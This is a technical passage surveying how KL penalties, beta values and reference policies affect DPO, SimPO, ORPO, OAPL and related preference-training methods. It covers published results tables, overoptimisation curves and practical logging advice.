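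The SimPO preference loss divides a response's log-probability by its number of tokens. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) recommends a β between 2 and 2.5. For a 200-token response, this multiplies the total log-probability by about 0.01, which is similar to the β of 0.01 that can suit DPO.

### How sensitive DPO is to β

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models with DPO on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Each starting model served as its own reference. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

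| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The Zephyr and Tulu 2 models had been trained with β = 0.1 from the same starting models. Values five to ten times smaller worked better here, but halving β from its best value took Tulu below its starting score, and halving it again ruined the model. The scores are given without margins of error, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be noise.

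Liu and colleagues traced part of this sensitivity to individual tokens. As β fell, the probabilities of a small group of tokens changed by very large factors. A log-probability difference of −10, for example, makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. The end-of-response token lost the most probability, and models trained with a smaller β generally wrote longer answers. A penalty on the whole response doesn't prevent this, because one token's change may be a small part of a sum over hundreds of tokens.

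### Other limits on drift

The learning rate, the number of training steps and early stopping also limit how far a policy moves. When the loss has a finite minimum, they determine how close training gets to that minimum, whereas β determines where it is.

When training starts at the reference, every log-ratio is zero and so is the gradient of the penalty, so the first updates have the same direction at every β. With plain gradient descent, a smaller β makes DPO's first steps smaller, because β multiplies the update. Adam and similar optimisers mostly cancel that factor.

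A low learning rate can therefore hide the effects of a β that is too small until training runs for longer. In the χPO experiment described earlier, for example, DPO's win rate fell as training continued at the same β. A low learning rate also slows both useful and harmful changes, whereas β determines how much reward a change must bring to outweigh its divergence penalty.

Early stopping requires a way to tell which checkpoint is best. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by the loss on held-out pairs, so the results in their table depend on early stopping as well as β. Other experiments suggest that this loss predicts quality poorly.

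### Quality against KL

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the usual way to measure overoptimisation. A fixed "gold" reward model replaces human raters and labels the data used to train a second reward model, the proxy. Researchers then track the gold score as a policy optimises the proxy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO shows the same pattern even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. For each model size they tried DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset. As KL from the reference increased, the win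 rate rose to a peak and then fell. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a dialogue dataset.

With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. At 128 pairs per step, that is about 180 steps, only about 30 steps after the learning rate reached its full value. The team evaluated only a few checkpoints in each run, so the true peak may have been somewhat earlier or later.

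The smallest model reached much higher KL under the same settings and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Part of IPO's apparent advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, which means something different in each loss.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the results with a curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models:

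gain = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero when d is e times larger, which means a KL about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. This curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more firmly than they support this formula.

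Neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted the win rate well. With IPO, ranking accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. Penalising length changed how the win rate varied with KL but didn't prevent the decline.

One proposed explanation resembles the robot-control problem described earlier. A DPO model implicitly assigns each unfinished response a value based on the values of all its possible continuations. When β is small, this value is close to that of the highest-valued continuation, so overestimating one token that never appears in the data can raise the value of the text before it. Rafailov and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, and their language-model experiments don't isolate the effect.

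### Fixed data against fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two kinds of training with the same IPO loss. (They print the target gap as β/2, which would make a larger β weaken the penalty, contrary to their own description. The original target is 1/(2β), or 5 instead of 0.05 at β = 0.1.)

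An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled a set of response pairs in place of human raters. The offline policies were trained directly on these pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model was trained on the same pairs and then used to judge new responses from the policy. Both kinds of policy had 770 million parameters in the main experiments and were compared at equal KL.

The comparison didn't equalise computation, since online training needs extra sampling and an extra model. Tuning, however, favoured the offline runs, which covered several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths. The online runs used one setting, partly taken from earlier work that had tuned it for summarisation.

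Win rates fell at high KL for both online and offline training. At equal KL, online training generally did better, and its best win rate was higher on all four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness.

This result complicates Huang and colleagues' explanation that online methods benefit from new feedback. During online training, a model fitted to the old pairs judged every new response, so the stand-in raters gave no new feedback. Tang and colleagues therefore tested five other explanations.

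The first was data coverage. They saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on the saved data in its original order would repeat the online run, so any difference in results had to come from the shuffling. On most tasks, training on the shuffled data was little better than ordinary offline training, although on the chatbot task it came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses can be slightly out of date.

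Even when both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model and remained far below that policy. This is probably because a preference loss changes the relative odds of two recorded responses, which may barely affect what the model generates if it almost never produced either one to begin with.

The online method's separate preference model judged responses more accurately than the offline policies did. It classified 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But a policy's accuracy didn't predict the quality of its responses. Online policies classified slightly fewer than half of the original pairs correctly and still wrote better answers than offline policies.

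Online training still outperformed offline training on most tasks when plain imitation of the preferred response replaced IPO. With imitation, however, offline training on the shuffled online data roughly matched online training, so coverage may matter more for imitation than for IPO. The gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

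The most effective change to the data was to take at least one response in each pair from the starting model. This agrees with the theory that data from the reference are especially useful, although the refusal experiments described earlier show that such data don't guarantee a good result.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied how often they refreshed the model that generated the training responses. In offline training it stayed at the starting model, and in online training it changed after every step. A program checked the mathematical answers, and a reward model scored the chat responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and the scores on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as judge:

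| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

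(The column headings in the paper's main chat table appear to be out of order. These figures follow the headings of another table that repeats some of the results.)

On mathematics, refreshing the generating model every 100 steps worked about as well as refreshing it after every step. On chat, training was too unstable at that interval, so the researchers used shorter ones. All the runs for a task shared the same starting model, prompt source and scoring method. But the DPO runs either kept the reference fixed or updated it along with the generating model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses. The mathematics runs also received correct feedback on every new answer, an advantage that Tang and colleagues' online runs lacked.

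Online training on only chat prompts lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Both chat scores rose, so the chat benchmarks alone would not have revealed the drop. Training on a mixture of chat and mathematics prompts avoided it, and the model scored 57.3 on MATH500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

### A reference that did not produce the data

The penalty protects against reward errors only if the reference mostly gives responses that the data cover. In the three-response example, suppose again that the reward model gives the unrated response C a reward of 2 and that β = 1. With the original reference, C gets a probability of 0.34, and the true reward is 0.38. If the reference instead gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, C gets a probability of 0.86, and the true reward falls to 0.11, which is below the new reference's own true reward of 0.20.

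A common remedy is to fine-tune the starting model on the recorded responses before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers usually use the preferred responses, while Tang and colleagues used both responses in every pair. Either choice brings the reference closer to the data. *Doubly robust alignment for large language models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the algorithm so that, with enough data, it converges on the right answer if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

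### A stronger reference

A developer can also choose a better model than the starting one as the reference. Rearranging the reward equation for a pair gives

log [π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x)] = log [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] + [r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/β.

The policy's odds are the reference's odds adjusted for reward. The adjustment shrinks as β grows, so with a large β the policy mainly learns to copy the reference's odds, which is useful if the reference is a good model.

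Liu and colleagues tried two stronger references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the score at the best β for each combination:

| Trained model | Before training | Itself as reference | Mistral-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
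| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The best reference for each model came from a related family, and a more capable reference was not always better. With Mistral-v0.2 as the reference, Tulu scored lower after training than before at every β, and its output degenerated at β = 0.1 and below. In the two successful combinations, the best β was 1.0, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model was its own reference. This fits the equation above, since a large β helps when the reference is worth copying.

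Liu and colleagues suggest that the trained model and its reference need to be similar, but four combinations are too few to tell what kind of similarity matters. Tulu, which is built on Llama 2, improved slightly with Llama 3 as its reference, even though the two models tokenise text differently.

### A reference that changes during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes two ways to update the reference. A soft update mixes a fraction α of the policy's parameters into the reference at every step. A hard update replaces the reference with the current policy every τ steps. In the paper's comparison, DPO and IPO raised the probability of responses outside the data, while the versions with an updated reference lowered it and raised the probability of the preferred responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites another method, M-DPO,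 that also did better with a changing reference than a fixed one.

An updated reference limits how far the policy moves between updates but not how far it moves in total, as the next section explains. But a fixed reference isn't always safer. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online mathematics runs, keeping the original reference made responses more likely to become extremely short, and validation rewards fell at the same time. A higher training speed also increased this risk.

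### Training without a reference

Removing the reference saves computation. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO took about 20% less time and 10% less GPU memory than a standard implementation of DPO. A developer using DPO can get much of this saving too if the data and the reference are both fixed, by computing the reference's probabilities once and storing them.

They mainly argue that DPO trains the wrong quantity. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response ten times the probability of the preferred one. With β = 1 and an implicit reward gap of 1, DPO has improved the preferred response's odds by a factor of 2.7, but the rejected response is still 3.7 times as likely. In their experiments, average log-probability per token gave the opposite order for almost half of the pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also describes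 this mismatch as common in DPO.

SimPO uses the average log-probability itself as the reward. Its loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ, usually between 0.5 and 1.5, is a margin. With β = 2 and γ = 1, σ reaches one half when the average token in the preferred response is about 1.65 times as likely as the average token in the rejected one. Meng and colleagues compare γ to the target in IPO, but IPO pulls a pair back if its gap grows too large. SimPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as DPO's does.

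The mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, because a KL penalty is supposed to leave some probability on responses that the reference favours. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a better ranking also didn't always mean a better model. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.005 raised the share of held-out pairs that Mistral ranked correctly by probability from 60.5% to 70.4%, but reduced its AlpacaEval score from 16.25 to 12.36.

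Without the length adjustment and the margin, a loss with no reference is the same as DPO with a uniform reference, which gives every possible response equal probability. The KL divergence from a uniform reference is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so the penalty becomes a reward for varied output. In the three-response example with correct rewards and β = 1, using a uniform reference raises the probability of C from 0.10 to 0.21, although C is worthless. For a language model, a uniform reference gives fluent text the same probability as random tokens.

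Liu and colleagues tested this plain version on Mistral-7B. It scored 12.84 at its best β (100), compared with 16.25 for DPO. Its responses had an average length of 745, compared with 359 for DPO and 205 for the starting model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites Liu and colleagues as showing that the reference is a necessary restraint. But their experiment doesn't settle whether SimPO needs a reference, because SimPO's length adjustment makes a large difference. When Meng and colleagues removed that adjustment, SimPO's score in their Mistral base setting fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero lowered the score to 16.8.

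Meng and colleagues name three other things that keep SimPO from drifting: a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of language models to learn new data without forgetting what they knew. None of these is part of the loss. They report a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, but they measured it on held-out preferred responses, so it can miss drift in the responses the trained model generates. They acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

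*ORPO* (2024) relies on imitation instead. Let p(y|x) be the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token. The loss is

−log p(y_w|x) − λ · log σ( log [p(y_w|x)/(1 − p(y_w|x))] − log [p(y_l|x)/(1 − p(y_l|x))] ).

The first term keeps the preferred response likely, and the second, weighted by λ, separates it from the rejected response. The model therefore stays close to the preferred responses in the data, and the quality of those responses limits how useful this restraint is.

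Meng and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2 after tuning each one. The base models had learned from public data, while the instruct models were finished chat models that generated their own training pairs. The numbers are length-corrected win rates:

| Starting model | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
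| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

SimPO's lead has some independent support, since SimPO matched or beat DPO in all four of Matrenok and colleagues' chat comparisons. The case for ORPO is weaker, because although it scored 14.7 against 13.42 for Zephyr, a DPO model trained with β = 0.1, Liu and colleagues reached 16.25 with DPO in a comparable setting by lowering β to 0.01. These benchmarks measure well-tuned models, so they give little evidence of how badly each method fails when the settings are wrong.

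### What to log

A developer should first record KL on fresh samples from the current model, which can be generated during offline training and don't need to be rated. Tang and colleagues used one response to each of 256 prompts. If the log-ratios of individual responses have a standard deviation of 20, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.25. Samples from an older model are not a valid substitute. Lanchantin and colleagues saw the variety of next-token choices collapse in every mathematics run except the offline one. But they point out that the offline responses came from the starting model, so the measurement couldn't have shown a collapse.

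The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses on held-out pairs show whether both are falling, which the gap between them does not. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the win rate first rose and then fell as preferred responses lost probability. A drop in the probability of preferred responses is therefore a reason to read new samples from the model and see which responses have become more likely.

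Responses getting longer or shorter during training can be a sign of trouble. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length, while in some mathematics runs they collapsed to very short lengths. They chose chat checkpoints using a reward score adjusted for length.

Measuring quality requires a judge that played no part in training, and tests of abilities that training didn't target, such as mathematics after chat training. It also requires enough prompts to detect small declines. Near 50%, a win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so it can't reliably detect a decline of 2 or 3 points. With 2,048 prompts, the standard error is about 1 point.

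If KL is rising and independently judged quality is falling, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint or train again with a larger β. If KL and quality are both still low at the end of the run, either β is too large or training has not gone far enough. Continuing the run can show which, because KL will level off if β is too large and keep rising if the learning rate was too low or there were too few steps.

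## Training in rounds on earlier samples

Many developers train in rounds, an approach between offline and online training. The model generates a batch of responses, trains on it for many steps, and then generates a new batch. Each round is a short offline problem because the responses stay fixed while the model changes. The responses come from an earlier version of the model, called the sampler, and with every step they become less representative of what the current model would generate.

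Large-scale training often uses earlier samples even when the developer wants it to be online. Ritter and colleagues explain that one program usually generates responses while another trains the model, so the first may use weights that are many steps old. Even with identical weights, the two programs can compute different probabilities for the same response.

OAPL is designed to train a model on samples from earlier versions of itself. At the start of each round, it copies the model's current weights to the sampler, which generates several responses to each prompt. The model then trains on these responses, with a KL penalty for diverging from the sampler. After a set number of steps, OAPL discards the batch and copies the new weights to the sampler.

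### The previous policy or the starting model

OAPL's reference therefore changes every round, and its loss does not involve the original model. By contrast, A*-PO, the method in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, trains on fresh samples but always measures the penalty from the original model.

GRPO can use both restraints. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) penalises KL divergence from a fixed reference and clips the ratio of the current policy's probability for a response to the sampler's. Once the ratio has moved far enough in the rewarded direction, clipping removes the incentive to move it further. Ritter and colleagues point out that this limit is weak. Every ratio is 1 at the start of a round, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, and if that step goes too far, clipping can't pull the model back, though a KL penalty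 to the sampler can.

### What repeated updates add up to

Suppose each round finds the exact optimum for the same reward r, with penalty strength β and the previous policy as the reference. By the formula for the best policy,

π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β),

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β),

and after K rounds

π_K ∝ π_ref · exp(K · r/β).

A single round from the starting model with penalty strength β/K would give the same policy. Even if each round changes the policy only a little, the K rounds together weaken the penalty by a factor of K.

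In the example where the reward model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2 but only B is good, five rounds at β = 1 have the same result as one round at β = 0.2:

| Round | Probability of C | True reward | KL from previous policy | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 2.02 |
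| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.18 |

The KL from the previous policy shrinks every round, so a developer who logged only that number would think training was stabilising. The five values add up to 0.70, but the final policy's KL from the starting model is 2.18, because KL divergences don't add up the way distances do.

New feedback changes the outcome. If people rate the samples from round one and the developer corrects C's reward to 0, B's probability reaches 97% after four more rounds. The exponent in the general formula contains the sum of the rewards from all rounds, so the early mistake still counts, but the later rounds outweigh it.

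If the reward model stays frozen, several rounds of training have no better target than one round with a smaller β. Fresh samples can still help training reach that target, because they include responses like C that a loss on the original data might leave unconstrained, but only new feedback can correct errors in the reward.

A penalty to the starting model stops the drift. Suppose we add one with strength α to the penalty on each round's movement. If ℓ is the log-ratio to the starting model, each round gives

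ℓ_new = (r + β · ℓ_old)/(α + β) + a constant for the prompt.

Repeating this leads to ℓ = r/α plus a constant, the optimum for a single penalty of strength α. β affects only how fast training gets there. With α = β = 1, each round covers half the remaining distance, and C's probability rises and levels off at 0.34.

### Regression without importance weights

Within a round, OAPL minimises the sum of

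(β · log [π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] − (r(x,y) − V̂(x)))²,

where μ is the sampler and V̂ is an estimate of the prompt's value from the group of responses to that prompt. This is the DRO loss with the sampler as the reference and no value network. It contains no importance weights, although the samples are old.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows what leaving them out changes. Let e = β · log(π/π*) be a response's distance from its target under the exact optimum π*. To minimise the negative of the penalised objective using the sampler's responses, the gradient must average

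[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] · e · ∇log π(y|x).

With the exact value V*, the regression gradient is the same up to a constant factor, except that it omits the ratio. Both gradients are zero at π*, where every e is zero. Omitting the ratio avoids its noise, but the regression then does not adjust for how common each response has become. The two methods can therefore settle on different policies if the model can't represent π*.

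An ordinary policy gradient doesn't have this property, even with an exact KL penalty. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem on a small table of probabilities in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. In the three-response example with correct rewards and a separate score for each response, the reward term is averaged over the fixed data and the KL term over the current policy. At β = 1, the two terms balance when B has a probability of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.54. At β = 0.5, they never balance, and B's probability goes to 1. The KL from the reference can't exceed 2.3 here, so no fixed multiple of it can offset a reward term that grows without limit.

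The AGRO method uses the DRO-P loss, with the variance computed separately for each prompt. Each response's baseline is the average of r − βℓ over the other responses in its group. Another version, for fresh samples, accounts for how training changes which responses appear.

These methods need at least two responses per prompt, but Zhang's alternative, token-level KLPO, needs only one. At each token, it takes the gradient of log π for the chosen token and subtracts the average of that gradient over the sampler's distribution. This difference averages to zero, and any error in the prompt's estimated value multiplies it, so the error adds noise but no bias.

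KLPO's target generally isn't π*, though, because it improves each token choice on the assumption that the sampler writes the rest of the response. It also needs the sampler's next-token probabilities, or extra tokens drawn from the sampler at each position, which a log of users' ratings won't contain. If a batch mixes several versions of the sampler, each version has its own target, and training reaches a compromise between them. Zhang leaves large-scale tests to future work.

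### How the baseline makes training cautious

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, argue that these regressions often work because they don't aim at the usual KL optimum. Let z = π/μ be the ratio of a response's new probability to the sampler's, and let b be the baseline. If the policy can be any distribution, the squared loss is lowest when

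log z + τ · z = (r − b)/β,

where τ is a number for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the same equation that described the effect of a wrong value in DRO.

If b equals V*, τ is zero and the solution is the usual exponential formula. If b is lower, τ is positive and the term τz limits the increase for the responses whose probability would rise most. At τ = 1, the left side is the function z + log z from χPO, so a low baseline can act like a χ² penalty. If b is higher, τ is negative and the policy favours high-reward responses more strongly than the KL optimum does. Sakhi and colleagues call this regime unstable because small errors in the reward can cause large changes in probability.

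They show that OAPL's formula for V̂ does not meet the condition for stability when the group is finite. Stability requires exp((r − b)/β) to average at least 1 over the sampler's responses. It averages exactly 1 within each group, but the loss effectively uses each response's advantage averaged over all the groups it could appear in, which brings the average below 1. For a problem the sampler solves 30% of the time, with groups of four and β = 0.1, the average is 0.69.

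In practice, A*-PO and OAPL use a larger β to estimate the value than to penalise divergence. A*-PO uses 0.5 for the value and 0.001 for the penalty. The larger β moves V̂ towards the average reward, which is never above V*, so τ is no longer negative. Sakhi and colleagues think this explains why using two different βs works. They propose setting the baseline to the group's average reward minus β, which guarantees τ is at least 1.

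The next table applies one exact round of this rule to the example where C is overrated, using the reference's average estimated reward of 0.5:

| β | Probability of C, KL optimum | True reward, KL optimum | Probability of C, lowered baseline | True reward, lowered baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
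| β → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the lowered baseline, C never takes over in a single round, however small β is. As β approaches zero, the ratio z becomes proportional to how far a response's reward exceeds the average, and it falls to zero for responses with below-average reward.

But the caution is relative to the latest sampler. A second round at β = 0.5 with the same wrong reward raises C from 0.26 to 0.51, whereas under the KL optimum C would rise from 0.66 to 0.95. The lowered baseline therefore slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

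Sakhi and colleagues tested the lowered baseline on Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics problems with four responses per prompt. They first varied β from 0.1 to 0.001 with a lag of 32 steps. Training with the lowered baseline was stable throughout, while OAPL's accuracy fell at small β and its responses lost variety. In a second test, they increased the lag to 128 and then 256 steps. The lowered baseline again gave higher accuracy than OAPL, whose responses either lost variety or became erratic.

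This version of OAPL used the same β for the value and the penalty, which the theory predicts will fail. The experiments therefore support the claim that the baseline matters, but they don't show that the new rule beats OAPL with a separate, well-chosen β for each.

Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about baselines through a different argument. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ · ∇log π to the update for every recorded response, which is the same as partly imitating all the data, good and bad. With an average baseline, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy training could choose. Lowering it by a δ proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, means the data need to cover only the policy used for comparison.

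This stronger guarantee applies to the penalised objective and assumes that the model can represent certain mixtures of any two of its policies. The assumption plays the same role as the convexity condition behind the supervised term in DPO, and Huang and colleagues doubt that the convexity condition holds for language models.

The KL term allows a single baseline to cancel every update at the optimum, as described earlier. Without it, the best policy gives only the highest-reward responses, so no baseline can make r − b zero for the others, and the updates continue to change the policy. Cao and colleagues note that the cancellation holds only if the model's own choices determine the outcome. If a model uses a tool with random results, the updates no longer cancel for each response, and training generally does not stay at the optimum.

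### When a program checks the answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right, which makes the reward nearly free of error. If C is a wrong answer, it gets a reward of 0 whenever the model produces it, and repeated rounds help. After five rounds at β = 1 with correct rewards, B has a probability of 98%, the same as C reached with the wrong reward.

Coverage is still limited because the program can only check answers that the model generates. If the sampler solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has only about an 8% chance of containing a correct one. If none is correct, all the rewards are zero, and comparing them with their average doesn't show which response to prefer. A*-PO can drop prompts where all eight initial responses are wrong. Its theory guarantees a near-optimal policy without special exploration only if the starting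 model has some minimum chance of solving each problem. Training in rounds can help, since a model that improves on easier problems may begin to solve harder ones.

When a checker assigns the rewards, a KL penalty is no longer needed to guard against mistakes in a reward model. It can still preserve variety in the outputs and protect abilities that the checker doesn't measure. Training on old samples also requires some constraint to keep the loss from diverging.

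### Evidence on dropping the KL penalty

In the AGRO experiments, Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, using only samples from the starting model. The model trained by policy gradient without a penalty got worse as training continued. AGRO with β = 0.01 reached higher accuracy than a policy gradient with a KL penalty on each token. With fresh samples, training without a penalty didn't cause a collapse, but it moved the model further from its starting point for the same improvement.

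*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can be restrained without a KL penalty. The method, TOPR, gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of −1. It trains on correct answers at full weight, as in imitation learning. Each wrong answer is weighted by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), capped at 1, so one that has become a hundred times less likely has a hundredth of its original weight. This shrinking weight gives the objective an upper limit.

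Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 16 sampled solutions to each problem in GSM8K, with no KL penalty. With an ordinary policy gradient, the model improved at first, then collapsed and produced mostly unusable output. PPO stopped improving because its clipping soon excluded most of the data. DPO did better than either, and TOPR did best. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's accuracy. Training only on correct answers was stable but less effective.

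TOPR also improved over several rounds, with each round's model generating the next batch. On GSM8K it reached 75.4% with randomly chosen samples and 79.6% when each batch had only one correct answer per problem and the rest were wrong.

Other training settings can also restrain the updates. Importance weights without the cap did as well as TOPR at first, but the updates grew during training, and a standard limit on gradient size was hiding the problem. When the researchers loosened that limit and used data in which 60% of the answers were wrong, the uncapped version ended up worse than the starting model, while TOPR still improved.

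The best baseline for TOPR can be high, which seems to contradict the case for a low one. Accuracy was highest when correct answers had about 10% to 20% of the total weight. If half the answers are correct, a 15% share requires a baseline of 0.7, well above the average reward of 0. A high baseline puts more emphasis on wrong answers, which is less dangerous in TOPR because their weights fade. They don't fade in the regression losses, so a baseline that suits one method may harm the other.

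The results for A*-PO seem to support penalising divergence from the starting model. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, A*-PO scored 76.2% on MATH500 with a KL divergence of 0.078 from the starting model, compared with 73.2% and 0.172 for GRPO. With the two smaller models, its KL divergence was again the lowest, but its accuracy was about the same as the other methods'.

However, A*-PO's penalty strength, β, is only 0.001. If half of the eight initial answers to a problem are correct, the estimated value is 0.72 and the target log-ratio for a correct answer is about 280. If correct answers already make up half the model's responses, their total probability can at most double, so training can't come close to that target. The learning rate and number of steps probably did more than β to determine how far the model moved.

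OAPL provides some of the evidence for dropping the penalty to the starting model. It beat GRPO with importance weights on three sets of competition mathematics problems, averaged over three runs. On a programming benchmark, it matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO, using about a third as many generated responses. The sampler was up to about 400 steps old in the programming runs. The chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts also rose for k from 1 to 256, which suggests that the model kept its variety. OAPL keeps a KL penalty to the sampler, though, so it shows that training can succeed without a fixed reference but doesn't test removing the KL penalty altogether.

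These experiments tested the models only on mathematics and programming, the skills they were trained on. So they can't show whether a model trained without a penalty for moving away from its starting point loses other abilities, as happened in the earlier experiment where training on chat prompts lowered mathematics scores.
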